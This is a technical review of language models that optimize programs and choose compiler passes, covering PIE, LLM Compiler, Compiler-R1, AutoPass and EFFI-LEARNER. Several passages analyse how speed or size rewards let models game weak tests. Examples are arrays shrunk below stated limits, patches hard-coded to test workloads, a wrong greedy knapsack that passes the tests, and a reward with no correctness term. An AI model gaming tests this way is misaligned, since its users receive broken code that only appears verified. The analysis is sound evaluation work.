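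Eight samples included at least one correct program 70.96% of the time. If each sample independently had a 38.55% chance of being correct, that figure would be about 98%. The failures must therefore be concentrated on particular programs that the model repeatedly gets wrong.

Shypula and colleagues suspected that always asking for 10/10 gave the model's rewrites too little variety. They tested this on CodeLlama 7B. Six samples at 10/10 included a correct program 59.95% of the time, while two samples each at 10/10, 9/10 and 8/10 did so 64.36% of the time. The result fits their explanation, but the lower tags may also have led to more modest rewrites that were easier to get right.

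To get more variety, Shypula and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write synthetic programs. Each prompt included two existing problems with solutions and requested a new program that reads the same input as the second solution but produces different output, so that existing test inputs would work for it. Of 10,000 attempts, 6,553 produced programs that were not already in PIE. Grouping those that behaved the same on the inputs left 3,314 distinct programs. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on PIE then wrote faster versions, and the researchers kept 1,485 pairs with a speedup of at least 5×. They call this self-play because one model creates the problems and another solves them.

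The extra synthetic pairs raised GPT-3.5's single-sample average from 2.70× to 3.02×, but its best-of-eight result only from 6.74× to 6.86×. Their variety seems to have mattered more than their number, since adding a similar number of the next-best human pairs made single-sample results worse. The synthetic pairs are riskier than the human ones because no contest judge had checked either program. Any check of the faster version could only compare it with the invented original on the available inputs. Keeping only speedups of 5× or more would also favor any broken programs that passed the check, for the same reason that best-of-eight does.

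### Comparison with human programmers

Each test pair includes the faster version that the contestant eventually wrote, and these human edits averaged a 3.66× speedup. GPT-3.5 with synthetic data averaged 6.86× when the best of eight attempts was counted, but only 3.02× with one attempt, which is less than the human average. Selection also raises the human average, because the test set includes only human edits that were correct and more than 10% faster.

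A harder comparison is with the fastest solution anyone submitted to the same problem. In November 2023, Shypula and colleagues reported a 4.06× speedup for these solutions and said their models had surpassed the best human performance. In the final version of their paper, the human figure is 9.56×, well above the models' 6.86×.

To compete with the 9.56× speedup of the fastest human solutions, Shypula and colleagues increased the number of samples to 40 per starting program and reached 9.64×. For each problem, they compared the model's fastest program with the fastest accepted human solution. The model produced 39,129 programs in total, compared with 118,841 human solutions, or an average of about 950 and 2,900 per problem. The model's attempts were much less evenly spread than the human solutions, however, because the three most common problems supplied more than 600 of the starting programs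 and so received thousands of attempts each.

The result shows that, with enough attempts and a way to test them, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 could roughly match the fastest programs in a large archive. Its lead of less than 1% is too small to show that it is better than people at making programs faster. Many contestants had no reason to speed up a working program, since it generally needed only to finish within the time limit. Every human solution had also passed the contest's own judging system, while the model's only had to pass PIE's tests.

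### How the failures break down

Shypula and colleagues also looked at the outputs that did not count as improvements, using GPT-3.5 trained with synthetic data:

| Outcome | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Did not compile | 12.51% |
| Failed 95–100% of tests | 27.59% |
| Failed 75–95% of tests | 12.08% |
| Failed 25–75% of tests | 10.84% |
| Failed at least one test, but no more than 25% | 6.90% |
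| Correct but slower | 9.93% |
| Correct and equally fast | 9.40% |
| Correct and faster, but by less than 1.1× | 10.75% |

The programs the model broke were usually badly wrong, so a few tests are enough to catch most of these errors. Longer programs were somewhat more likely to go wrong (the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.26). Speedup was less correlated with length (−0.11). PIE's programs are short, with a median of about 360 tokens in the test set, so correctness could be a bigger problem in ordinary software. *CppPerf* (2026) collects 347 speed improvements from 42 established C++ projects, and 39% of the improvements change more than one file.

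Roughly 4% of the programs the model wrote in a single attempt failed at least one test but no more than a quarter of them. A smaller set of tests would have let some of these programs through, and a more thorough set might reject some that PIE counts as correct. Shypula and colleagues read 120 of the model's optimized programs and found 10 whose speedup came from allocating smaller arrays. Because of these, they cautioned that the tests may not cover every case.

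## How much of the speedup came from better algorithms

Shypula and colleagues read those 120 programs to find out what kinds of edit made them faster. The programs came from their best model, GPT-3.5 fine-tuned with synthetic data, and the researchers sorted its changes into four groups:

| Kind of change | Share of changes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 34.15% | Storing and reusing results instead of recomputing them by recursion |
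| Input and output | 26.02% | `scanf` and `printf` instead of `cin` and `cout` |
| Data structures | 21.14% | Plain arrays instead of vectors |
| Miscellaneous | 18.70% | Removing unnecessary initialization |

These figures are shares of the edits, so they don't measure how much of the speedup came from each kind of edit. A third of the edits could account for nearly all of the time saved, or for very little of it.

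The percentages are consistent with 42, 32, 26 and 23 changes out of 123. The researchers therefore seem to have recorded barely more than one change per program, although some of the programs they print clearly combine two. Their algorithm group is also broader than strictly algorithmic gains, because it includes removing redundant checks, which doesn't affect how running time grows with input size. Some of the data-structure changes, such as introducing a hash map, may affect that growth. If the sample was spread evenly over the test set, more than 70 of the 120 programs solve one of three problems. "About a third" is therefore a rough figure for this model on this test set.

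### An example of each kind

One printed program reads a list of ranges and counts the numbers that lie in all of them. The answer depends only on the largest start and the smallest end. The slower version stores all the starts and ends, sorts both lists and then uses one element from each. The model's version keeps a running maximum and minimum:

```cpp
for (int i = 0; i < m; i++) {
    scanf("%d%d", &a, &b);
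    if (a > max) max = a;
    if (b < min) min = b;
}
```

Sorting takes O(m log m) time, while a single pass takes O(m). The single pass gives the right answer for any list of ranges, so this is a legitimate algorithmic gain. But the edit also replaces `cin` with `scanf`, so the measured speedup combines the algorithmic gain with faster input.

In a program that only adds up numbers, the whole edit would be replacing `cin >> x` with `scanf("%d", &x)`. This change is also legitimate, and it can matter a lot. According to a University of Illinois programming course, some contest solutions exceed the time limit with `cin` and `cout` but pass with `scanf` and `printf`. The USACO Guide, a training site for programming contests, describes settings that speed up `cin` itself for problems with large inputs.

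However, the same substitution works in almost any contest program, so a model can learn it as a habit without understanding the problem. It helps little in software that doesn't read long lists of numbers as text, and it speeds up a program only by a constant factor.

Even this edit can introduce an error. If `x` is a 64-bit integer, `%d` is the wrong format and typically fills only half of it. If the other half is already zero, small positive inputs are still read correctly, so a test suite with only small numbers would miss the mistake.

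Shypula and colleagues don't print any of the ten array cuts, but one of their other examples shows how such a cut could work. The original program computes factorials modulo 1,000,000,007. It fills a table of 100,005 entries before reading n, then prints one of them. Suppose the problem allows n up to 100,000, and an optimizer shortens the table:

```cpp
long long num[1005] = {0, 1};
for (i = 2; i <= 1004; i++)
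    num[i] = num[i-1] * i % 1000000007;
```

This shortcut does about 1% of the original multiplications and is correct for n up to 1,004. For the other 98,996 allowed values, it reads past the end of the array, which C++ leaves undefined, so it may crash or print nonsense. If no test uses n above 1,004, the program passes and counts as a large improvement. One test with n = 100,000 would almost certainly expose the error.

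The model's actual edit to this program was legitimate, since it dropped the table and multiplied only up to n. The speedup still depends on which values of n the tests use, because the edit avoids nearly all the work at n = 10 and almost none at n = 100,000.

Contestants often allocate larger arrays than they need, and cutting an array down to the problem's stated limit is safe. Shypula and colleagues call the ten speedups possibly spurious but don't report how many of the arrays ended up below the limit. Ten out of 120 is about 8%, though with a sample this small the true rate of such speedups could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. Dropping the slowest tests may have let more undersized arrays through, since the tests with the largest inputs were the most likely to be dropped.

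Similar shortcuts appear in larger codebases. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark of real software projects, describes patches that hard-code properties of the test workload, such as the expected shape of an array. These patches produce large speedups that would disappear if the input changed slightly.

### How input size changes the result

Truu, in *Measuring the Overhead of Iostreams*, gives a simple model of why a better algorithm may not show up in a measurement. A program that reads N numbers and then does work proportional to N² takes

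$$T(N) = A + BN + CN^2,$$

where A is the fixed cost, B the cost of reading one number and C the cost of one step of calculation. A linear algorithm replaces the last term with CN. Typically B is much larger than C, so N has to be fairly large before the last term matters.

Some round figures, chosen for illustration rather than measured, show how this plays out. Suppose starting the program takes 1 millisecond, and reading a number takes 200 nanoseconds with `cin` or 100 with `scanf`. Aalto University tells its programming students to expect more than a billion elementary operations per second, so a simple step can count as 1 nanosecond. Let sorting take 3N log₂N nanoseconds, since comparisons in a sort are harder for a processor to predict. The table gives the speedup from making one change and leaving the rest of the program alone:

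| N | N² program: faster input | N² program: linear algorithm | Sorting program: faster input | Sorting program: single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01× | 1.01× | 1.01× | 1.00× |
| 1,000 | 1.05× | 1.83× | 1.09× | 1.02× |
| 10,000 | 1.01× | 34× | 1.42× | 1.13× |
| 100,000 | 1.00× | 475× | 1.63× | 1.23× |

With 100 numbers, startup takes nearly all the time, so no edit makes much difference. For the N² program, the better algorithm starts to save more time than the input routine change just above that size, and the input routine soon hardly matters. The two edits would get equal speedup scores if the tests stopped at 100 numbers, but scores hundreds of times apart if the tests went up to 100,000.

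Removing a sort is different, because log N grows slowly. In this model, the faster input routine saves more time than removing the sort until N exceeds 13 billion. Making both changes, as the language model did in the ranges program, gives a 2.34× speedup at N = 100,000. Most of that speedup comes from the faster input routine, so it would be misleading to classify it as algorithmic because the sort is gone.

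Optimizing the slowest lines doesn't always give the largest speedup. *Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* (2026) describes a program in which two print statements took the most time. One optimizer targeted them and achieved a 1.21× speedup. Another reduced the algorithm's complexity from O(m + n) to O(m), made several lower-level changes, and achieved 2.38×.

### Testing for the growth rate directly

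Instead of timing programs on fixed tests, one can measure how their running time grows with input size. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for Python. The tool enlarges an example input in various ways and records the program's running time and memory use at each size. It then fits a curve for each complexity class, such as O(n) or O(n²), and picks the class with the smallest error, with a preference for simpler classes.

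The tool and a human reviewer assigned the same time-complexity class to 84% of 125 sampled solutions. Some classes are hard to distinguish by timing. For example, when the input grows from a thousand to a million items, an O(n log n) program's time per item only doubles, and noise or memory effects can hide or imitate that increase.

In the benchmark, models must write a correct solution in a required efficiency class. Qwen3 32B, an open model, solved 70.0% of the problems when any correct program counted, but only 43.5% when the program had to be in the most efficient class known for the problem. The best score on the harder task was 51.8%, from a model that solved 80.0% without the requirement. Errors by the tool probably lower the scores for efficient programs somewhat, so the real gaps may be smaller.

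On the same benchmark, the best score for solving a problem in every class that human solutions cover, including the slow ones, was much lower, at 6.5%. This score is a poor measure of optimization because models often failed to write a deliberately slower program, even though adding an unnecessary sort to a linear solution would have been enough.

Newer models still have trouble finding efficient algorithms. *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) altered contest problems so that the original solution no longer worked, then checked whether the models' programs passed the tests and how fast their running time grew. For every model, the share of problems solved within five attempts was higher than the share of programs that were both correct and efficient enough. The gap was 9.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.7 for GPT-5.4. It overstates how many programs pass the tests but are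 too slow, because the first measure counts a problem as solved if any of the five attempts is correct, while the second counts each program separately.

One of the problems is a knapsack task, which is to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The sampled programs took items in order of value per unit of weight, an incorrect method that still passed all the functional tests. With a limit of 10, they would choose an item of weight 6 and value 9 over two items of weight 5 and value 7 each, which are worth 14 together. The correct method, dynamic programming, generally takes longer, so a speed reward with the same tests would favor the wrong program.

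Models may also be able to produce a better algorithm than the one they write by default. In *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025), most of the six models tested wrote more efficient solutions on a set of 202 LeetCode problems when the prompt included the sentence "Optimize the time complexity of your algorithm".

### What a model learned from a speed reward

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of CWM 32B, an open model from Meta, one for correctness alone and the other with an added speed requirement. They compared each copy's fastest passing program out of 20 on each of 302 Python contest problems. On 224 problems, both copies passed and their speeds differed by at least 1%. The speed-trained copy was faster on 200 of those.

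Another language model, GPT-OSS 120B, then judged why the faster program won, without knowing which copy had written it. It judged each pair ten times. Chambon and colleagues kept the 174 pairs for which it identified the faster program at least three times. These are the reasons for the speed-trained copy's wins:

| Reason for the win | Share of the 174 pairs |
|---|---|
| Faster input or output | 47% |
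| Constant-factor change | 34% |
| Refinement of the same algorithm | 6% |
| Mathematical shortcut | 6% |
| Better data structure | 2% |
| Different algorithm | 1% |

The shares don't add up to 100%, since the 174 pairs can include some that the other copy won.

The judge separately assessed whether the faster program was in a better complexity class. Against the correctness-only copy, the speed-trained copy won with a better complexity class in 13% of pairs, or about 23 programs, a little more than half the 22% rate of the fastest human solutions in the dataset. When Chambon and colleagues compared the speed-trained copy with the human solutions directly, the human solutions won with a better complexity class in 16% of pairs and the model in 7%.

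The 13% is measured against a stronger baseline than PIE's 34%, so the lower figure does not show that models have become worse at algorithms. PIE's edits improve a contestant's slow program, whereas the baseline here is the best of 20 programs by a capable model, which may already use the best algorithm. If it does, only faster input handling and other small savings are left. On hard problems, where the correctness-only copy was presumably less likely to have found the best algorithm, the figure rises to 25%.

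The judge is the weakest part of this comparison. It picked the faster program only 68% of the time, and only 59% of the time when comparing the speed-trained copy with humans. However, when the researchers checked its labels for the two copies by hand, its complexity labels were right in 94.8% of cases. About 22% of the pairs have no label. Chambon and colleagues suspect that these contain more of the subtle improvements, because a change in input handling is easy to spot, so 47% may be too high. The judge also had to choose one main reason per pair, so its labels don't show when an edit combined several.

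A better complexity class didn't always produce a large speedup, even though the researchers had generated larger inputs to bring out such differences. In one problem, the fastest human solution used a loop of up to 300,000 steps. The model replaced the loop with a formula, but the total time fell only from 17.2 to 13.5 seconds (1.28×). In another, replacing a search through the possible moves in a card game with a formula cut the time from 55.1 to 9.2 seconds (5.96×). These problems have an average of around 122 timed tests, and at that number, 9.2 seconds is about 75 milliseconds per test. Most of that is probably Python's startup time, which no edit to the program could remove.

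## 2023 to 2024: Models that choose compiler passes instead of writing code

PIE's best model got nearly two in five programs wrong on its first attempt, so it is useful only to someone with tests that can pick out the good ones. A model that chooses compiler passes avoids most of this problem. It reads a program and outputs a pass sequence, such as this one for LLVM:

```
module(default<Oz>),module(iroutliner)
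```

The compiler then runs its standard `-Oz` passes, followed by one that moves repeated code into shared functions. Because no code from the model ever runs, a bad choice of passes should make the program larger or slower but still correct. This is true only if every available pass preserves the program's behavior and LLVM applies the passes without bugs, in whatever order the model lists them.

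A group at Meta built the first language models that choose compiler passes, and all of them minimized code size rather than running time. Size is easier to train on because it doesn't vary between measurements and can be measured without running the program. But a search for small code can keep a broken program without anyone noticing.

### Learning from an autotuner

Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on a million functions in unoptimized LLVM IR. An autotuner, a program that tries many pass sequences and keeps the best, supplied the sequences the model learned from. For each function, the autotuner tried random sequences for 780 seconds, removed any passes that made no difference to the best sequence, and then tried the best sequences from all the other functions. It compiled each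 function about 37,000 times on average, and the search took 9,016 processor-days.

Each training answer contained the pass sequence, the number of IR instructions before and after optimization, and the optimized code. Only the sequence is needed when someone uses the model, but training it to predict the code as well raised its improvement over `-Oz` on a validation set from 4.15% to 4.95%.

These are the results on 100,000 new functions:

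| Method | Extra compilations | Functions made smaller | Functions made larger | Improvement over `-Oz` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autotuner | 2.5 billion | 6,764 | 0 | 5.03% |
| Language model | 0 | 4,136 | 526 | 3.01% |
| Language model, keeping `-Oz` where it is smaller | 5,721 | 4,136 | 0 | 3.52% |

The percentages are the instructions saved divided by the new total. As a share of the `-Oz` total, the model's 3.01% saving is 2.9%. All of it came from fewer than 6% of the functions, because the model output plain `-Oz` for the rest. This was usually the right choice, since the autotuner found nothing better than `-Oz` for 93.2% of them. AutoPhase, an older method that chose passes with PPO but without a language model, produced more instructions overall than `-Oz`.

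If the researchers had used the model's predicted code directly, they could have ended up with programs that didn't compile or gave wrong results. On the validation set, about 91% of the predicted code compiled and 70% matched the compiler's output character for character. On the 100,000 test functions, 21.9% of the predictions compiled but didn't match. Some of these differed only in harmless details such as variable names, but others were wrong. In one, the model miscalculated the lowest 8 bits of a 64-bit constant. Cummins and colleagues couldn't tell which predictions were correct by running them, because many of the functions came without inputs.

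Reading the code doesn't always settle the matter either. One function contained this loop:

```c
int i = 2;
while (i * i < y)
    i += 1;
return 2;
```

The model deleted the loop and kept `return 2`. The researchers list this as an unsafe optimization because the loop never ends when `y` is the largest 32-bit integer. But `i * i` overflows once `i` reaches 46,341, which is undefined behavior in C, so deleting the loop is arguably legal under the refinement standard that Alive2 uses.

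### Feedback from the compiler, and more samples

The 2023 model predicted how many instructions would remain after its pass sequence ran, which the compiler can check immediately. In *Compiler generated feedback for Large Language Models*, Grubisic, Cummins and colleagues (2024) found that when the prediction was right, the sequence usually matched the autotuner's, so a wrong prediction was a useful sign that it might not. They compiled the model's sequence, added the actual instruction counts and any errors to the prompt, and trained the model to try again.

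Grubisic and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback. The most successful left out all information about the model's predicted code, which also made it about ten times faster to produce. It raised the improvement over `-Oz` from 2.87% to 3.4%. The other two kinds included information about the predicted code and added only 0.19 and 0.4 percentage points. The researchers suspect that this information was mostly noise.

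Sampling the original model repeatedly worked better than feedback. A single answer achieved 57% of the autotuner's gain, the best of 10 samples about 86%, and the best of 100 samples 98%. Picking the best sample is more reliable for instruction count than for speed, because instruction counts have no measurement noise. However, the lowest count could still result from a compiler bug that removed instructions the program needed.

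Choosing passes does not guarantee correct code in LLVM. Nobody has proved its whole optimizer correct, and Meta's next model provided good evidence that it isn't. Grubisic and colleagues' claim that choosing passes keeps the code "provably correct" is therefore too strong. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, makes a similar overstatement when it describes the result of a valid choice as "guaranteed to be valid".

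### LLM Compiler

Cummins and colleagues built LLM Compiler by further training Code Llama, in versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained it first on 401 billion tokens, mostly LLVM IR and assembly, and then on 145 billion tokens, mostly for a task they call compiler emulation. For this task, they applied a random list of 1 to 50 passes to an unoptimized program and trained the model to predict the resulting code and its size.

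After this stage, 95.6% of the larger model's predicted code compiled, but only 20% matched the compiler's output exactly. The 2023 model's 70% exact-match rate isn't a fair comparison because that model was mostly predicting the effect of plain `-Oz` on short functions, which is probably much easier than predicting the effect of a random list of passes.

The researchers trained the model on a further 84 billion tokens to choose passes. The examples came from another random search, which ran 22 billion compilations on 4.5 million programs. The search tried lists of up to 50 passes, but after the researchers removed passes that had no effect, the average list had 3.84. The resulting binaries were 7.1% smaller on average than with `-Oz`.

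The main test used MiBench, a suite of 24 benchmark programs for embedded systems, which the researchers split into 2,398 pieces. The 13B model's pass lists produced code that was 4.88% smaller than with `-Oz`. The model made 1,466 pieces smaller and 299 larger. Compiling each piece a second time with `-Oz` and keeping the smaller result increased the reduction to 5.26%. Without that fallback, GPT-4 Turbo and the ordinary Code Llama models, which had no training on this task, produced slightly larger code than `-Oz`.

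On a separate set of 500 programs, the 7B model saved 5.12% and the autotuner 6.63%, so the model captured 77% of the available gain with no search. The same set shows where the gain came from:

| Training of the 7B model | Saving over `-Oz` |
|---|---|
| Pass-choice examples only, from scratch | 4.79% |
| Code Llama, then pass-choice examples | 4.94% |
| Code Llama, 546 billion tokens of IR, assembly and emulation, then pass-choice examples | 5.15% |
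| The same, then disassembly training | 5.12% |

Training on the 546 billion tokens added about 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all the remaining improvement came from imitating the search results, so their quality mattered a great deal, including whether the pass lists were safe to use. These results do not measure speed, which Wei and colleagues later tested on assembly.

### Pass lists that broke programs

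Some LLVM passes change a program's behavior on purpose. One of them, `internalize`, hides a file's functions from other files so that later passes can delete any that look unused. This is fine when the file is the whole program but breaks a library that other programs call. A search for small binaries would tend to select such a pass, so Cummins and colleagues removed the passes that don't preserve behavior, along with analysis passes and utilities that don't optimize anything. That left 167 of the 346 options in LLVM's optimization tool.

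The remaining passes were all legal, but running them in unusual orders could still expose bugs in LLVM. To catch these, the researchers built PassListEval, which tests a pass list on 164 C++ programs from HumanEval-X, a set of short programming challenges. Each comes with a reference solution and unit tests. PassListEval works as follows:

1. It optimizes each reference solution with the candidate list.
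2. It compiles the unit tests separately with a conservative `-O2` sequence, so that the candidate list can't break the tests themselves.
3. It links the two together and runs the result.
4. It rejects the list if any compilation fails or any of the 164 programs crashes, which they do when a test fails.

The researchers ran the filter on 1,704,443 different pass lists, each of which had produced the smallest binary found for at least one program. It rejected 167,971 (9.85%). The search had optimized only for size, so it had also selected lists that trigger compiler bugs, and the model would have learned to imitate them without the filter.

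A search for smaller binaries can favor some of these bugs, because a compiler that wrongly deletes code produces a smaller binary. But the 9.85% figure doesn't measure how large this effect was. Cummins and colleagues don't give a failure rate for the lists that lost the search, and that rate might have been just as high. Their figure also combines lists that crash the compiler, which a user would notice at once, with lists that silently produce broken programs. A rejected list may also have worked on the program it was chosen for, since PassListEval tests it on different programs.

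Testing pass lists instead of programs made the check practical. Running 1.7 million lists on 164 programs takes about 280 million compilations, little more than 1% of what the search had already used. The check also worked for the millions of training programs that had no tests of their own. However, a list can pass on all 164 programs and still break the program it is meant to optimize.

### What 164 programs can miss

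*Lost in translation* (2019) notes that compiler developers typically test the standard optimization levels heavily in each new version, and argues that stopping a standard sequence early should therefore still give a working program. A random list of passes has not had this testing. *The Unseen Delta* (Liu et al., 2026) describes COTest, a tool built specifically to find bugs that appear only under certain combinations of optimization settings.

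Even heavily tested pass sequences contain bugs that tests can miss because only particular code triggers them. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) gives an example in which LLVM's `-O3` copies one function into another and `instcombine` then simplifies the result incorrectly, so the program calculates the wrong memory offset. *Targeted Testing of Compiler Optimizations via Grammar-Level Composition Styles* (2025) reports 18 previously unknown bugs in LLVM and MLIR, a related compiler framework. Four produced wrong code and 14 were crashes.

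PassListEval checks each pass list on 164 programs, which should be enough to remove most lists that often break programs, but it will miss most of those that rarely do. If the 164 programs are a random sample, a list that breaks 1% of all programs has about a 19% chance (0.99¹⁶⁴) of breaking none of them. For a list that breaks one program in a thousand, the chance is about 85%.

The real check is probably weaker than this, because the 164 programs are not a random sample. They are short solutions to textbook-style problems, such as finding whether any two numbers in a list are close together, and are unlikely to contain much low-level hardware code or multithreaded code. The tests are also thin, as the original HumanEval problems average 7.7 assertions each, according to *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations in Compilers?* (2025).

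Larger test suites can miss compiler bugs too. In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) compiled 309 Debian software packages with and without each of 45 LLVM bugs, all since fixed, that could make the compiler produce wrong code. Random testing tools had found 27 of the bugs. Almost half of those 27 changed the machine code of at least one package, but the packages' own test suites failed only twice. The researchers examined some of the changes by hand and found that each either had no effect or could cause an error only in very specific circumstances.

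Marcozzi and colleagues conclude that such bugs seldom affect deployed software. That is reassuring for standard compilation, but it also means that a passing test suite is weak evidence that the compiler made no mistake. A 9.85% failure rate for pass lists on 164 short programs looks high when known bugs caused so few failures across 10 million lines of real code, although the numbers can't be compared directly because one counts pass lists and the other counts bugs. Unusual pass orders probably cause much more obvious errors than the standard ones do.

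For the MiBench results, Cummins and colleagues added another test-based check. They first ran PassListEval on every pass list the model produced and substituted `-Oz` for any that failed. They then linked the optimized pieces into complete programs and compared their outputs with those of versions compiled at `-O2`. Unlike PassListEval, this differential test runs the programs that the model optimized. It covers only behavior that the benchmark's inputs trigger, and it would miss a bug that affects both versions in the same way. The researchers advise users to rigorously test any optimization the model suggests.

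### Checking disassembly by compiling it again

Cummins and colleagues also trained LLM Compiler to turn assembly back into LLVM IR, which would let a compiler optimize a library again without its source code. For this task the model has to write the code itself, so it can't rely on compiler passes to keep the program correct. The researchers used a round-trip check, compiling the model's IR back to assembly and accepting it as correct if the result was identical to the original. The 13B model produced IR that compiled for 905 of 2,015 pieces of assembly, and 13.8% of the 2,015 passed the round-trip check.

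This check rejects correct IR that compiles to slightly different instructions. It can also miss errors that matter if the IR is optimized further. For example, LLVM IR can mark an addition as never overflowing, and this mark often has no effect on the assembly. A model could add the mark wrongly and still pass the round-trip check, and a later optimizer that relied on the mark could then break the program.

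### Reinforcement learning on pass sequences

LLM Compiler learned only from the autotuner's examples. *Compiler-R1* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) added reinforcement learning, as did *AwareCompiler* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with many of the same authors. Both still rewarded smaller code. *AutoPass* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) aimed for faster code but did not train a model.

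| System | Objective | Reported result | Requirements for a pass sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler-R1, 7B | Fewer IR instructions | 8.46% fewer than `-Oz` | Readable output, otherwise `-Oz` |
| AwareCompiler, 1.5B | Fewer IR instructions | 30.03% fewer than unoptimized code | Valid format, successful compilation |
| AutoPass | Shorter running time | 1.043× over `-O3` on x86-64, 1.117× on ARM64 | Permitted passes and settings, successful compilation, well-formed IR |

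Compiler-R1's reward is

$$r = w_f R_{\text{format}} + w_a\,\alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{original}} - N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{original}}},$$

where the two N's are instruction counts, R is 1.5 if the model follows a set procedure and 0 otherwise, and the remaining symbols are fixed weights. The formula has no term for whether the program still works. Suppose a program has 1,000 instructions, and a sound pass sequence leaves 500. Another sequence triggers a bug that deletes 100 more, including some the program needs. The fraction in the reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so training would favor the broken version. Pan and colleagues don't report any such case, but nothing in their reward would have exposed one.

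The training programs came from *CompilerGym* (2021), a toolkit for compiler experiments that can detect when a compiler's results aren't reproducible. This check is useful for training, but it can miss a mistake that the compiler makes every time.

The model in Compiler-R1 receives 56 statistics about the program, such as the numbers of branches and memory loads, instead of the program itself. It can call two tools. One measures a pass sequence against `-Oz`, and the other searches for a better sequence if the first attempt fails. With GRPO training, the 7B version beat OpenTuner, a conventional autotuner that saved 6.09%, and took 26 seconds per program, compared with OpenTuner's 200. A 7B model trained only on examples saved 4.66% with the best of 40 attempts, but it had no search tool, so the difference isn't all due to reinforcement learning.

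The 3B version's results suggest that the search tool matters. It followed the full procedure on only 45.56% of the test programs, yet it saved 5.12%, compared with 3.87% for the 1.5B version, which followed the procedure far more often. Pan and colleagues note that the 3B version occasionally skipped the required measurement and went straight to the search, though they don't say how many of its failures this explains. The measurement covered only size, so skipping it didn't bypass a correctness check. The format reward was supposed to teach the procedure, but the model could still earn the size reward without following it.

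AwareCompiler's 30.03% is much higher than Compiler-R1's 8.46% only because it is measured against unoptimized code. The compiler's standard `-Oz` setting achieves 29.98% on the same measure, so AwareCompiler's best model practically ties with it. The 3B and 7B versions did worse than `-Oz`. Lin and colleagues included a compilation test in the reward, which would penalize pass sequences that crash the compiler but not those that make it produce a wrong program.

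AutoPass uses an existing model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to edit LLVM's `-O3` sequence over three rounds, with running times and compiler reports as feedback. It returns to `-O3` whenever its own sequence is slower, so no program can score below 1×. Without that rule, 6 of 31 programs in one x86-64 test became slower, and the worst ran at 0.784× its original speed. The average speedup was still 1.040×, compared with 1.057× for OpenTuner after 500 attempts.

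Li and colleagues allow only passes that already appear in `-O3`, and the edited sequences on x86-64 were on average 94% similar to the original. They are therefore much closer than a random list to what LLVM's developers test. Before timing a sequence, AutoPass also runs LLVM's verifier, which checks that the IR is well formed, for example that the program defines every value before using it. The verifier doesn't compare the program with the original, so it accepts a well-formed program that gives the wrong answer.

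## 2024 to 2026: Rewriting code repeatedly after running it

AutoPass left its language model's weights alone and improved a pass sequence by timing it and trying again. Researchers had already used the same idea on source code, where the model writes the program itself. A typical loop goes like this:

1. The model writes a program, or receives a slow one to improve.
2. A harness runs the program on the visible tests and records errors, running time and sometimes memory use.
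3. The harness puts these results into a new prompt, along with the program.
4. The model writes a new version.
5. If the new version passes the visible tests and does better than the current one, it replaces it.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the loop returns the best program it has kept, and the researchers score that program on hidden tests.

This method doesn't change the model's weights, so it works with models that researchers can't train, though each program requires several calls to the model. Afterburner, a later system, does train a model on such a loop. The projects differ mainly in what they put into the prompt at step 3 and in how strictly they apply step 5.

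### Line-by-line profiles

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *EFFI-LEARNER*, give the model a profile of each line of its Python program. One profile lists how long each line took across all the visible tests, and another lists how much memory it used. Their introductory example is a function that finds the one number in a list that doesn't appear twice:

```python
for i in range(len(nums)):
    if nums.count(nums[i]) == 1:
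        return nums[i]
```

The time profile shows that the second line took 30.9 of the 31.2 milliseconds, because `count` scans the whole list for every element. The model's new version combines all the numbers with exclusive-or, which cancels out pairs of equal numbers, and takes 0.11 milliseconds. This is an algorithmic gain, from quadratic to linear time. The new version is correct only because the problem guarantees that every other number appears exactly twice. For the list 1, 1, 1, 2, which breaks this guarantee, the old code returns 2 and the new code returns 3.

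Most of the gains were much smaller. Huang and colleagues ran five rounds of rewriting on EffiBench, a set of 1,000 LeetCode problems with highly rated human solutions. The average running time fell from 0.36 to 0.28 seconds for GPT-3.5's programs (1.29×) and from 0.31 to 0.28 seconds for GPT-4's (1.11×). Both models' programs still took about twice as long as the human ones. GPT-3.5 made most of its gain in the first three rounds.

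The paper's headline result is an 87.1% cut in running time for StarCoder2 15B, measured on about four programs. The model solved only 0.7% of the problems before optimization (about seven) and 0.4% after it (about four), and Huang and colleagues compare running times only where both versions pass the hidden tests.

They also varied the feedback. These are the average running times in seconds:

| Feedback to the model | CodeLlama 70B | GPT-3.5 |
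|---|---|---|
| Initial program | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Only a request to improve it | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Overall running time, peak memory and total memory use | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Memory profile by line | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Time profile by line | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Both profiles | 0.47 | 0.28 |

CodeLlama made its programs slower unless it had a time profile. On speed, GPT-3.5 did nearly as well with the three overall numbers as with both profiles, but its memory use multiplied by running time rose by 24% with the overall numbers and fell by 92% with both profiles.

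*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, points out that the loop works only on programs that already pass the visible tests. Huang and colleagues report the change in the share of problems solved on the hidden tests for 16 models, and the share fell by 0 to 0.5 percentage points. They call this a minor decrease and attribute it to edge cases that the visible tests miss. But the percentages are out of all the problems, most of which these models never solved. CodeLlama 34B went from 13.5% to 13.0%, a net loss of about one in 27 of its correct programs.

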